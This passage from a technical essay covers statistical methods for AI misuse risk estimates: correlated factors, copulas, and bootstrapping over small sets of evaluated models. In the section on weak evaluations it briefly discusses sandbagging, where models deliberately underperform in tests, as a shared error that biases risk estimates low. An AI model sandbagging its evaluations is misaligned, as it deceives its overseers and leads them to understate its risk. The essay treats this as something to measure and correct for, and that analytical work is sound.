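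Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, concluded that the choice of input distributions probably affects the result more than the inclusion of correlations does. Which matters more in a given estimate depends on how wrong the distributions are and how strong the omitted correlations are. In the three-factor example, correlations of 0.5 widen the range as much as raising the standard deviation of D from 0.4 to 0.65 would. When there is little data, it is easy to omit correlations of that size or to understate the standard deviation by that much.

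### Chains and alternative routes

For two events A and B with known probabilities, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use a formula from credit-risk analysis:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ × √[P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Here ρ is the correlation between the events themselves, each counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an attack consists of two steps that each succeed with probability 0.1. If the steps are independent, both succeed with probability 0.01. If ρ is 0.5, that probability is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times as high.

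A chain of conditional probabilities already includes this dependence. The first step succeeds with a probability of 0.1, and the second succeeds with a probability of 0.55 if the first has, so the chain gives the same 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. Adding a correlation would count the dependence twice.

Suppose instead that either step alone would be enough to cause harm. The chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of the two probabilities minus the chance that both do. This is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19 if the steps are independent and 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.055 = 0.145 if their correlation is 0.5. Positive correlation lowers the risk here because both steps succeed together more often. The expected number of successes is 0.2 in both cases, so if two successes do twice as much damage as one, the expected damage doesn't change.

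The same contrast appears in reliability engineering, where a series system works only if all its parts work and a parallel system works if at least one does. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of copula functions in error assessment*, express the error from wrongly assuming independence as the true value minus the value under independence, divided by the value under independence. For the two attack steps, this gives +450% for the chain and −24% for the alternative routes. They also show that the sign of the error can differ between forms of dependence, so knowing how the parts are arranged is not enough to predict it.

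If harm occurs only when two filters both miss a request, the factors in the risk estimate are the filters' failures. Filters that tend to miss the same requests therefore offer less protection than independent filters with the same failure rates.

The probabilities of two events limit how correlated they can be. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a correlation of −1, the formula gives a probability of −0.123, which is impossible. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculate that the correlation between these events must lie between −0.327 and 0.763. For the two attack steps, the lowest possible correlation is −0.11, at which they never both succeed.

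A weak positive correlation can greatly increase the probability that rare events occur together. If two independent steps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that both succeed is 1 in a million. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase.

More complicated systems combine chains and alternative routes. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculated the failure probability of a pressure tank from ranges for six components. When they assumed independent events, the result was 2.95 to 4.05 failures per 100,000. When they set different correlations at different points in the system, and let one of them take any value, the upper end rose to 6.55 and the lower end hardly changed.

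### Joint extremes and the choice of copula

The variance formula uses one number for each pair of factors to describe how their errors generally tend to move together, but that number does not determine how often both errors are extreme at once. Tail dependence, the tendency of one quantity to be extreme when another is, matters for risk estimates because the worst outcomes often require several factors to be unusually high.

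Analysts can model correlation between the factors with a copula, a function that joins their separate distributions into a joint one without changing them. Perrier cites Sklar's theorem, by which every joint distribution can be split into its separate distributions and a copula. An analyst can therefore choose ranges for C, E and D first and then decide how they depend on each other.

Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how decision analysts can use the normal copula with correlations assessed by familiar methods. In each Monte Carlo run, a computer draws one number for each factor from bell curves with the chosen correlations. It converts each number into a percentile, such as the 80th, and takes the value at that percentile of the factor's own distribution. The calculations for R above used this copula implicitly, since the logarithms of lognormal factors joined by a normal copula jointly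 follow a bell curve.

With a t copula, the computer also divides all the numbers in a run by the same random quantity before finding the percentiles. A small divisor pushes every factor towards an extreme in that run. Lower values of a setting called the degrees of freedom make these joint extremes more common.

The next table compares the two copulas for a pair of factors with a correlation setting of 0.5, using four degrees of freedom for the t copula. It shows the chance that the second factor exceeds a given percentile of its distribution when the first exceeds the same percentile of its own.

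| Percentile | Independence | Normal copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The normal and t copulas differ moderately at the 95th percentile, but at the 99.9th the t copula makes a joint extreme about five times as likely as the normal copula does. At higher percentiles, the chance that one factor is extreme when the other is keeps falling towards zero under the normal copula but levels off at about 25% under this t copula. Even with a correlation of zero, the t copula would keep this chance at about 8%, so uncorrelated factors are not necessarily independent.

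The choice of copula therefore affects the far tail of R much more than its 90% range. The choice is also hard to justify from data, because an analyst with 30 evaluated models would expect fewer than one to lie above the 99th percentile on even a single factor. Comparing the results under both copulas at least shows whether a decision depends on the choice.

### When neglected correlation overstates risk

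According to the NRC's guidance, an analyst who neglects the state-of-knowledge correlation will underestimate both the mean risk and its uncertainty. This is right for components that share one estimate and have to fail together, because the correlation is positive and the calculation multiplies the probabilities. That doesn't mean neglecting a correlation always understates risk.

The errors may be negatively correlated. For example, if an analyst calculates C by dividing a known number of successes by an estimated number of attempts, overestimating the attempts makes D too high and C too low. With a correlation of −0.5 between C and D, assuming independence overstates the chance of more than 3,000 successes by a factor of four. A formula may also divide by one of the factors, which changes the sign of the covariance term. The hazard index for fish, for example, divides by body mass, so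 if heavier people eat more fish, the positive correlation narrows the index's range.

Even when all the correlations are positive, whether they raise or lower the chance of exceeding a threshold depends on the threshold. As the correlations go from 0 to 1, the chance of more than 3,000 successes rises from 3% to 13%, but the chance of more than 100 falls from 81% to 70%. This is because positive correlation widens the distribution, which puts more probability at both ends. A misjudgement that doubles each of six factors makes their product 64 times too high, and one that halves each makes it 64 times too low, so correlated error is not evidence that an estimate is too low.

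Correlation has similar effects in other kinds of calculation. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* concerns estimates of a product's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal. It reports that ignoring correlations can make the variance of the result too low or too high, and that analysts can predict which with little data. In some cases, the effect on the decision was minimal.

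*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) found that a Monte Carlo simulation that treated all inputs as independent made errors in both directions when used to judge whether an AI agent was likely to break a rule. When the test placed no restrictions on how the inputs might be correlated, the simulation consistently underestimated the worst-case risk and missed many violations. When the test specified medium or high correlations, it overestimated the true risk and raised too many false alarms, especially under a strict security threshold.

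## Why capability, elicitation and deployment move together

The correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 in the three-factor example were arbitrary. To choose better values, an analyst has to ask what connects capability, elicitation effort and deployment scale. Researchers have measured some of these connections, but others are supported mostly by argument.

### Capability and extra computation

Tests usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this limit for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The two oldest models levelled off early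 and later ones generally kept improving, but the test had only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks and a medical one, going beyond the usual limit added 1.3 points or less.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, found that newer models gained more than older ones from extra inference compute in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports such gains as changes in time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' horizon grew from about 2 hours to 14. The second gain is much larger in hours, but the multipliers are similar, about 6 and 7.

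The trend over time is better evidence that the multiplier grows with capability. AISI found that the trend in horizons over the past year of releases was about 60% steeper at the larger budget than at the smaller one. If horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated earlier, the multiplier for the larger budget would grow almost threefold in a year.

Other results do not fit this pattern. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four Qwen3.5 models worked on one packing puzzle with up to 50 million tokens. The larger models' scores levelled off sooner, and all four models reached similar best scores. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models gained almost nothing on hacking tasks when their token limit doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million.

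How a model uses its tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones under the same total token budget. Splitting the budget tended to help newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks in this comparison, and a few of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

### Capability and scaffolds

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and organises its work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether weaker models benefit more from an elaborate scaffold by running ten open-weight models in a simple one and in a more elaborate one called OpenCode. On 300 software repair tasks, OpenCode raised the success rate by 6 percentage points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 for the strongest, but the difference between those gains is only ten tasks. Among DeepSeek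 models, those of middling strength gained most. On two benchmarks with more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models consistently benefited from OpenCode.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this prediction. He tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, and by 22 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. These figures exclude attempts that hit a software fault, and if those attempts count as failures, both gaps halve. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

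The model's family may therefore matter as much as its strength. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard data on 18 models and found that the same change of scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others' on GAIA, the benchmark Starace used. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

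All these studies vary computation or scaffolds. None compares how much weak and strong models gain from fine-tuning, so there is even less evidence on that part of elicitation.

### Percentage points, multipliers and testers' effort

Most of these studies report gains in percentage points, but E in the example is a multiplier, and a larger gain in points can correspond to a smaller multiplier. If better elicitation raises a weak model's success rate from 5% to 30% and a strong model's from 40% to 80%, the strong model gains more points (40 against 25) but has the smaller multiplier (2 against 6).

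The 100% limit on success rates also lowers the multiplier for strong models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software-repair results for the same models in different scaffolds. GPT-4o's success rate ranges from 23.2% to 38.8%, a multiplier of 1.7, while the rate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranges from 73.2% to 77.6%, a multiplier of 1.06. A model that already succeeds 73.2% of the time cannot have a multiplier above 1.37. Odds have no upper limit, and the multiplier measured in odds is still smaller for the Claude models, at 1.3 compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o. However, the comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differ between the two groups and the second group mixes two models.

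Testers may also put more effort into some models than others. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main study of time horizons and put less work into eliciting the rest. An analyst who applied the same multiplier to all of METR's scores would overcorrect those of the two tuned models. This one case does not show that testers generally favour stronger models.

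Errors in C and E can be linked even if the true values are not. If the analyst calculates E by dividing a high-effort score by C, overestimating C makes E too low by the same factor, and the errors cancel in C × E. The errors do not cancel if E comes from tests of another model.

Capability and elicitation are therefore probably positively correlated for long hacking attempts and difficult mathematics, but the sign of the correlation is unclear for scaffolds. In the three-factor example, changing the correlation between C and E from −0.5 to 0.5 would widen the 90% range from a factor of 6.2 to 9.4 on either side of the median. An analyst who cannot determine the sign can report both ranges.

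### Capability and deployment

A better model is useful to more people, so capability and deployment scale are probably positively correlated among models that anyone can use. Price weakens this correlation, because a cheap model of moderate ability may receive more queries than a more capable but expensive one. Developers can reverse the correlation by restricting access to the models they consider most dangerous.

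In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface and below 1 for access limited to approved users. It can be above 1 for downloadable weights, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. They assumed the values in their cyber-risk calculation for illustration.

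In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for use in securing their software. The company cited a large increase in hacking ability, so this is a case where unusually high capability (C) sharply reduced deployment (D).

A developer could also release such a model for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Deployment would rise, but capability on those requests would fall to the weaker model's level. An analyst who combined the unrestricted model's hacking scores with the safeguarded version's user numbers would overstate the risk to the extent that the safeguards caught hacking requests.

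A developer can also reduce a model's capability before releasing it widely, for example by removing cyberattack material from the training data. If the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, C and D would rise together, but C would rise less than it otherwise would. If the developer published the weights, users could try to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning, which would raise E.

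A single correlation coefficient describes such policies badly. Suppose log C and log D have a correlation of 0.5 across models, with the example's standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. If developers then cut the deployment of the most capable tenth of models by a factor of 100, the correlation across all models falls to about −0.25, but it is still about 0.44 among the other nine-tenths. For an unreleased model, simulating the developer's decision is better. Each run draws C, then whether the developer restricts a model with that C, and then D for that type of release.

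### Elicitation and deployment

Wide release can raise elicitation effort, because more people look for effective prompts and scaffolds and share what they find. It also brings in casual users who put little effort into elicitation. The correlation between deployment and elicitation may therefore be positive if E describes the most skilled users and negative if it describes the average user.

Limited budgets make the correlation negative. In AISI's hacking tests, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 100 such attempts, or many more with a lower token limit. Combining the number of cheap attempts with the success rate of expensive ones would overstate R.

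### Release date as a common cause

Capability, elicitation and deployment all rise over time, so they correlate across models even if none of them affects another. Newer models are more capable, and more people use AI than two years ago. Elicitation has improved too, partly because AI models can now build scaffolds for one another. In one test from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built by stronger models raised a model's score by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds it built for itself.

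Suppose that log C and log D each rise by 1, a factor of ten, over two years in which developers release models at a steady rate. Individual models scatter around the two trends independently, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The trend adds 1/12, or 0.083, to both variances and to the covariance, so

correlation = 0.083 / √[(0.09 + 0.083) × (0.16 + 0.083)] = 0.41

Removing the trend is right when the analyst wants a range for one model with a known release date. The estimates of C and D can start from the trend values for that date, so only the correlation between their deviations from the trend matters, and here that correlation is zero. Using 0.41 would treat change over time as uncertainty about the model.

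Removing the trend is wrong when estimating the total risk from all models released in the two years. The later models combine high success rates with many attempts, which raises the total whatever the cause. Leaving elicitation aside, multiplying the average success rate by the total number of attempts would understate the total by 29%. A forecast for a future model that could arrive in one year or in three should also include the trend, because a later arrival would raise both factors.

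Adjusting for the release date can also hide a real effect. If people use AI more because it has become more capable, the adjustment removes part of the influence of capability on deployment.

A trend may also stop fitting the data. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly exceeded its earlier trend for hacking ability, and it could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. Mythos Preview is far above the old trend in C and, because its release was restricted, probably below it in D. Deviations from the trend can therefore be negatively correlated even though the factors rise together.

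### One weak evaluation can lower every factor

In the method Murray and colleagues propose, experts are shown the hardest benchmark task a model can solve and use it to estimate the factors. If the evaluation fails to bring out the model's full ability, all these estimates can be too low. This can happen because the evaluators made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

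Murray and colleagues argue that explicitly representing the possibility of under-elicitation would introduce a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk across all their models. They expect its estimated probability to influence the results more than any other parameter. They give this as a reason for future work but do not calculate the effect.

The effect of a shared evaluation error depends on how many factors rely on that evaluation. Suppose a risk estimate R is the product of six factors. Each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 log10 units, and a shared evaluation error with a standard deviation of 0.15 units affects all six equally. The independent errors contribute 6 × 0.2² = 0.24 to the variance of log10 R. The shared error is added six times before squaring, so it contributes (6 × 0.15)² = 0.81, more than three-quarters of the total. If only one factor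 relied on the evaluation, the evaluation error would contribute 0.15² ≈ 0.02, less than a tenth of the total.

Under-elicitation also biases the estimates downward. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the evaluation was weak, in which case each of three factors is really twice its estimate. R then has a 30% chance of being eight times its estimate. A simulation that drew the three errors separately would put this probability at 0.3³, or 2.7%. Correcting for the shared error multiplies the mean of R by 3.1, while separate errors would multiply it by only 2.2. As with the two valves, the simulation has to draw the shared quality of the evaluation once per run. If E already includes a correction for under-elicitation, the analyst should not add another.

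The likelihood of sandbagging is hard to estimate. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but it had no evidence at the time that they did so spontaneously. Too little elicitation effort is easier to check for. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, look at whether the score is still rising at the token limit, although a flat curve does not rule out gains from a better scaffold. Outside evaluators may also rely on the developer's claims. METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation, so an error in those assertions could have affected every conclusion that relied on them.

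An evaluation can also overestimate a model's capability if the model has seen the test problems in training. Every factor derived from the score may then be too high as well. Whether the score is too high or too low, the errors in the factors are positively correlated.

### Feedback from attackers and defenders

The factors can also influence one another after release. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt attacks if attacks succeed more often, but their method does not model this covariance. If attempts are proportional to the square root of the success rate, doubling the success rate raises attempts by 41% and multiplies R by 2.8. Under this assumption, log R deviates from its central value by 1.5(x + y) + z, where x, y and z are again the deviations of log C, log E and log D from theirs. The 90% range for R widens from a factor of 7.7 to 12.8 on either side.

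Losses also give defenders a reason to improve their defences. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% in simulated networks without active defenders, and 0% to 55% after the researchers added AI defenders. These results don't show how quickly losses lead real organisations to adopt active defence.

Suppose the success rate falls with the square root of the number of successes, so that twice as many successes would reduce it by 29%. Combining this with the attackers' response gives

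deviation of log R = [1.5(x + y) + z] / 1.75

The divisor is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5, because additional successes strengthen the defence against further ones. The range narrows from a factor of 7.7 under independence to a factor of 4.3. The exponents are invented, but they show that feedback can move the result in either direction. If defenders take two years to respond and the estimate covers one year, only the attackers' response affects it.

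The table lists the main mechanisms and the kind of correlation that each produces.

| Mechanism | Factors | Sign | Kind of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models make better use of long attempts | C and E | Positive in hacking and mathematics, otherwise unclear | Across models |
| Scaffolds help some models more than others | C and E | Varies with task and model family | Across models |
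| Success rates cannot exceed 100% | C and E | Negative if E is a multiplier of the success rate | Across models |
| Analyst divides a high-effort score by C to obtain E | C and E | Negative | Correlated error |
| Better models attract more users | C and D | Positive | Across models; correlated error before release |
| Developers restrict dangerous models | C and D | Negative | Across models; correlated error before release |
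| Open weights allow copying and fine-tuning | E and D | Positive | Across models |
| Attackers divide a fixed budget among attempts | E and D | Negative | Correlated error |
| All factors rise with release date | All three | Positive | Across models; correlated error if the date is unknown |
| Several estimates rely on one flawed evaluation | All factors derived from it | Positive | Correlated error |
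| Success attracts more attempts | C and D, E and D | Positive | Correlated error; dependence between events |
| Losses prompt better defence | C and D | Negative | Correlated error; dependence between events |

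## Resampling from a small set of evaluated models

An analyst who has estimates of C, E and D for several models can take the correlation from those estimates instead of guessing it. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. Resampling whole models keeps each model's C, E and D together, which preserves any tendency for them to be high or low at once. But this only helps with some questions, so the analyst should first decide what to estimate.

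### Choosing what to redraw

The table gives invented estimates for six models in order of release, with logarithms to base 10.

| Model | log C | log E | log D | log R | R (successes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 63 |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 50 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2,000 |
| 5 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1,600 |
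| 6 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 16,000 |
| Mean of logs | −2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 316 |

The last figure, 10^2.5, is the geometric mean of R, a typical value on the logarithmic scale. Resampling models shows the uncertainty in this mean, or in the growth of R from one release to the next. It doesn't give a range for the next model, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual models. Resampling tasks or attempts instead shows how much one model's measured capability would change with other tasks of the same kind.

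Risk studies mostly resample tasks rather than models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests AI agents on hacking and defence, resamples the challenges in the hacking benchmark Cybench, keeping the three attempts at each challenge together. For GPT-5.5's success rate of 94.0%, this gives a 95% range of 87.2% to 99.2%. *BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on security flaws in real software, resamples software repositories and the flaws within them, and describes the resulting range as the success rates to expect on another benchmark drawn from the same source. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR resamples task families, tasks and attempts independently for each model. None of these ranges depends on how much the models differ from one another.

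Even studies that compare or average many models usually hold the set of models fixed. *SHARP* (2026) tested 11 models on 901 prompts to measure social harms. Each time it redraws the prompts, it uses the same draw for every model, so the effect of an unusually easy draw largely cancels out when the models are compared. With this method, 44 of the 55 pairs of models differed clearly in their average loss on the worst 5% of prompts.

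In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models the same 200 radiology questions. Given no supporting evidence, the models answered 73.5% correctly on average. Resampling the questions gave a 95% range of 67.7% to 79.2%. Treating all 6,800 answers as independent would have given a range of about one percentage point either side of the average. The resampled range is much wider because a hard question tends to be hard for many models, so adding models would hardly narrow it. The range also doesn't show how the average would change with a different 34 models.

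The choice of models can affect a safety decision. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing the model would add little risk beyond that of existing open models, using three of them as the baseline. Meta gives bootstrap ranges for the chemical and biological tests and warns that they merge uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from variation in a model's answers. These ranges do not account for the possibility that a different choice of baseline models would change the conclusion.

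Some papers state this limit. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) resamples questions and answers while keeping its six models fixed, and warns that its ranges do not describe a broader population of model families. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives a similar warning. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, chooses the unit to suit each result, resampling its 14 test tasks for the leaderboard and 24 models (12 in one version) for a correlation across models.

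### Whole models or separate factors

To bootstrap the typical value of R with whole models, a computer draws six models from the table at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean of their log R. One draw might be models 4, 1, 6, 6, 3 and 4. Their log R values sum to 17.5, so the mean is 2.92 and the geometric mean of R is about 825, compared with 316 for the original six. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 90% of the results form the range. Any given model is missing from about a third of the draws.

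With separate resampling, the computer draws a new sample of models for each factor. It might take C from models 4, 1, 6, 6, 3 and 4 and E from models 2, 2, 5, 1, 3 and 6. A high average C then doesn't make a high average E or D more likely.

For a mean, the analyst can calculate the width of the range without a simulation. The variance of the mean of six draws is one-sixth of the variance of the values drawn. Among the six models, log R has a variance of 1.34, so

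standard deviation with whole models = √(1.34 / 6) = 0.47

Under a normal approximation, the 90% range extends 1.645 × 0.47 = 0.78 log10 units either side, a factor of about 6.0. With separate resampling, only the variances of the three log factors count:

standard deviation with separate factors = √[(0.187 + 0.047 + 0.280) / 6] = 0.29

This gives a factor of only about 3.0. The difference comes from the covariance terms, which account for 62% of the variance of log R. Across the six models, log C has a correlation of 0.93 with both log E and log D, and log E and log D have a correlation of 0.99. Only whole-model resampling preserves these correlations. If the covariances had a negative sum, separate resampling would have given the wider range.

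Both methods centre on 316, but for other quantities separate resampling also gets the centre wrong. The ordinary average of R, which an analyst needs to estimate total damage, is about 3,260 successes per model. Separate resampling in effect multiplies the averages of C, E and D, which gives about 1,070. One of the six models exceeds 10,000 successes a year, so a randomly chosen model has a 17% chance of doing so. Only two of the 216 combinations of C, E and D from the table exceed 10,000, so separate resampling puts the chance below 1%.

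Joint resampling requires a value for every factor for each model. If one source has hacking scores for some models and another has usage figures for different ones, no model has both values to resample together, and the analyst has to assume a correlation between the factors.

### The limits of six models

Six models can form only 462 different resamples, ignoring the order of drawing, and more computer runs cannot add to that number. The mean of log R in a resample also cannot fall below 0.8 or rise above 4.2, the lowest and highest values in the table. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) had a similar problem, since the historical data often gave it only six values for an input. The largest model's share of computing power had varied between 0.10 and 0.46, and the paper sampled future shares from a wider range, 0.05 to 0.5. Widening the range is sensible, but how far to widen it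 is a judgement.

The bootstrap range is also somewhat too narrow in small samples. The variance of 1.34 is the sum of squared deviations divided by six. Dividing by five corrects for measuring the deviations from the sample's own mean, and gives 1.61. The multiplier of 1.645 is also only right when the standard deviation is known, and six models give only a rough estimate of it. Student's t distribution accounts for this with a multiplier of 2.015. The 90% range then extends 2.015 × √(1.61 / 6) = 1.04 log10 units either side, a factor of about 11, which is nearly twice the bootstrap's. This calculation assumes that log R roughly follows a bell curve across models, which is difficult to check with only six.

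The correlations are also uncertain. If the data come from a joint normal distribution, an observed correlation of 0.93 among six models has an approximate 90% range of 0.62 to 0.99. If two factors were uncorrelated, 31% of samples of six models would still show a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Resampling whole models preserves such chance correlations as if they were real.

The range doesn't reflect errors that affect every model equally. If weak elicitation had made all six values of C too low by a factor of two, every resample would be too low by the same factor, and the range would be no wider. The range does reflect independent measurement errors, because they add to the differences between the models.

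To predict R for one further model, the analyst has to add the variance of a single model to the variance of the mean:

1.61 × (1 + 1/6) = 1.88

Multiplying the square root of this, 1.37, by 2.015 gives 2.76 log10 units, a factor of about 575. The resulting range, about 0.5 to 180,000 successes a year, is too wide to be of much use. The calculation also assumes that the new model is another draw from the same population, although R in the table rises steeply with release order.

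### When the models follow a trend

A straight line through the six values of log R, with releases evenly spaced, explains about 92% of their variance. This pattern is realistic, since *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the capability and release-date ranks of 757 models. If there is a trend, "the typical value" describes the middle of the period covered, and estimating the value for the next model requires fitting the trend.

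In the example, the line implies that each release multiplies R by about 4.5, with a 90% range of 2.8 to 7.1. It predicts about 60,000 successes a year for a seventh model, give or take a factor of about 14. The table compares the five calculations.

| Calculation | Central value | Factor either side | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical value, factors redrawn separately | 316 | 3.0 | 104 to 960 |
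| Typical value, whole models redrawn | 316 | 6.0 | 53 to 1,900 |
| Typical value, t interval | 316 | 11 | 29 to 3,500 |
| One further model, ignoring release order | 316 | 575 | 0.5 to 180,000 |
| Seventh model, following the trend | 60,000 | 14 | 4,400 to 830,000 |

The bootstrap resamples models together with their release dates and fits a new trend line to each resample. Removing the trend lowers the correlation between log C and log D from 0.93 to 0.39, so most of that correlation came from both factors changing over time. The correlation between log E and log D remains at 0.95, but neither detrended correlation can be estimated precisely from so few data points.

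The narrower prediction depends on the trend continuing, and in this example the trend can't continue for long. The lines for C and E imply a success rate (C × E) of 0.60 for the seventh model and 1.4 for the eighth, but a success rate can't exceed 1.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month. It resamples tasks, runs and models separately to see how each affects the forecast. Its 80% range for the date is mid-2028 to mid-2030. The paper attributes most of the uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the results apply outside the tests, neither of which the resampling includes. It also expresses low confidence in a faster trend for 2024 and 2025, because that trend is based on only seven frontier models.

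AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a simpler check, leaving out one model at a time. The estimated doubling time is 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on any one model. Three months earlier, however, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Leaving out old models also cannot show that new ones, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, will break the trend.

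### Models from the same lineage

The bootstrap treats each model as an independent draw, but many models share a developer, a base model or training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one probably built on the other, did so in 97% of those cases. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, so a set of leading models may contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. These figures concern answers to test questions, and models' elicitation multipliers or user numbers may be correlated to a different degree.

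Treating related models as independent makes the range too narrow. Listing every model in the example twice would narrow the whole-model range from a factor of 6.0 to a factor of 3.5 without adding any information.

The analyst can account for related models by grouping them into lineages and resampling whole lineages, keeping each model's factors together. *Omni2Web* (2026) uses the same procedure for test items that come from the same web page. Each resample draws as many pages as the original set has, with replacement, so a page drawn twice contributes all its items twice and a page that isn't drawn contributes none.

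Resampling related items as groups, rather than one at a time, often widens uncertainty ranges. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares models' research ideas, resampling groups of related comparisons made the ranges 11% to 27% wider than resampling individual comparisons. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), grouping made them about 1.5 times as wide.

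With very few groups, the result depends on how the models are grouped. Suppose the six models form three lineages, pairing 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Redrawing lineages gives a factor of 8.5 either side instead of 6.0, but there are only ten different resamples. A t interval based on the three lineage means gives a factor of about 105. If the pairs are instead 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4, each lineage has a mean log R of exactly 2.5. Every resample then gives the same answer, and the resulting zero-width range is not credible.

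*Commutator Memory* (2026) does not treat ranges based on three groups as formal 95% ranges. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples groups of related tasks on two leaderboards, one with 12 groups and the other with 3, and treats the results only as stress tests. On the leaderboard with 12 groups, the number of models in the top tier fell from 13 to 4 when the resampling kept related tasks together, so grouping can also make a result look more certain.

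It can be hard to decide which models belong together because developers often don't disclose their training data. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from genetics to compare models by the text they generate, and recovered known families and sub-families. An analyst could use this method when the documentation is incomplete, although similar output doesn't prove a shared origin.

Another option is to limit how many related models enter the data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) included at most three models from any one paper, because related models could make the estimates look too certain. This limit removed about 50 models. A second analysis modelled the dependence directly and gave consistent results.

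A hierarchical model keeps all the data by splitting each value into a part shared by the lineage and a part specific to the AI model. *Computational Typology* (2025) applies this method to languages, which also descend from common ancestors. It estimates the correlation between features separately for language families and for individual languages. The estimate for individual languages was 0.50, with a range from −0.67 to 0.98. Six AI models would be far too few for such a split without strong assumptions from outside the data.

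### A study that redraws its models

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) resampled language models to test the correlation between their forecasting accuracy and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises benchmark results. They had 29 models from seven companies forecast quantities such as measles cases, house prices and the size of a treasury in a strategy game, giving five percentiles for each. The study concerns forecasting skill rather than a product of risk factors, but it has the same statistical problem of a small set of related models.

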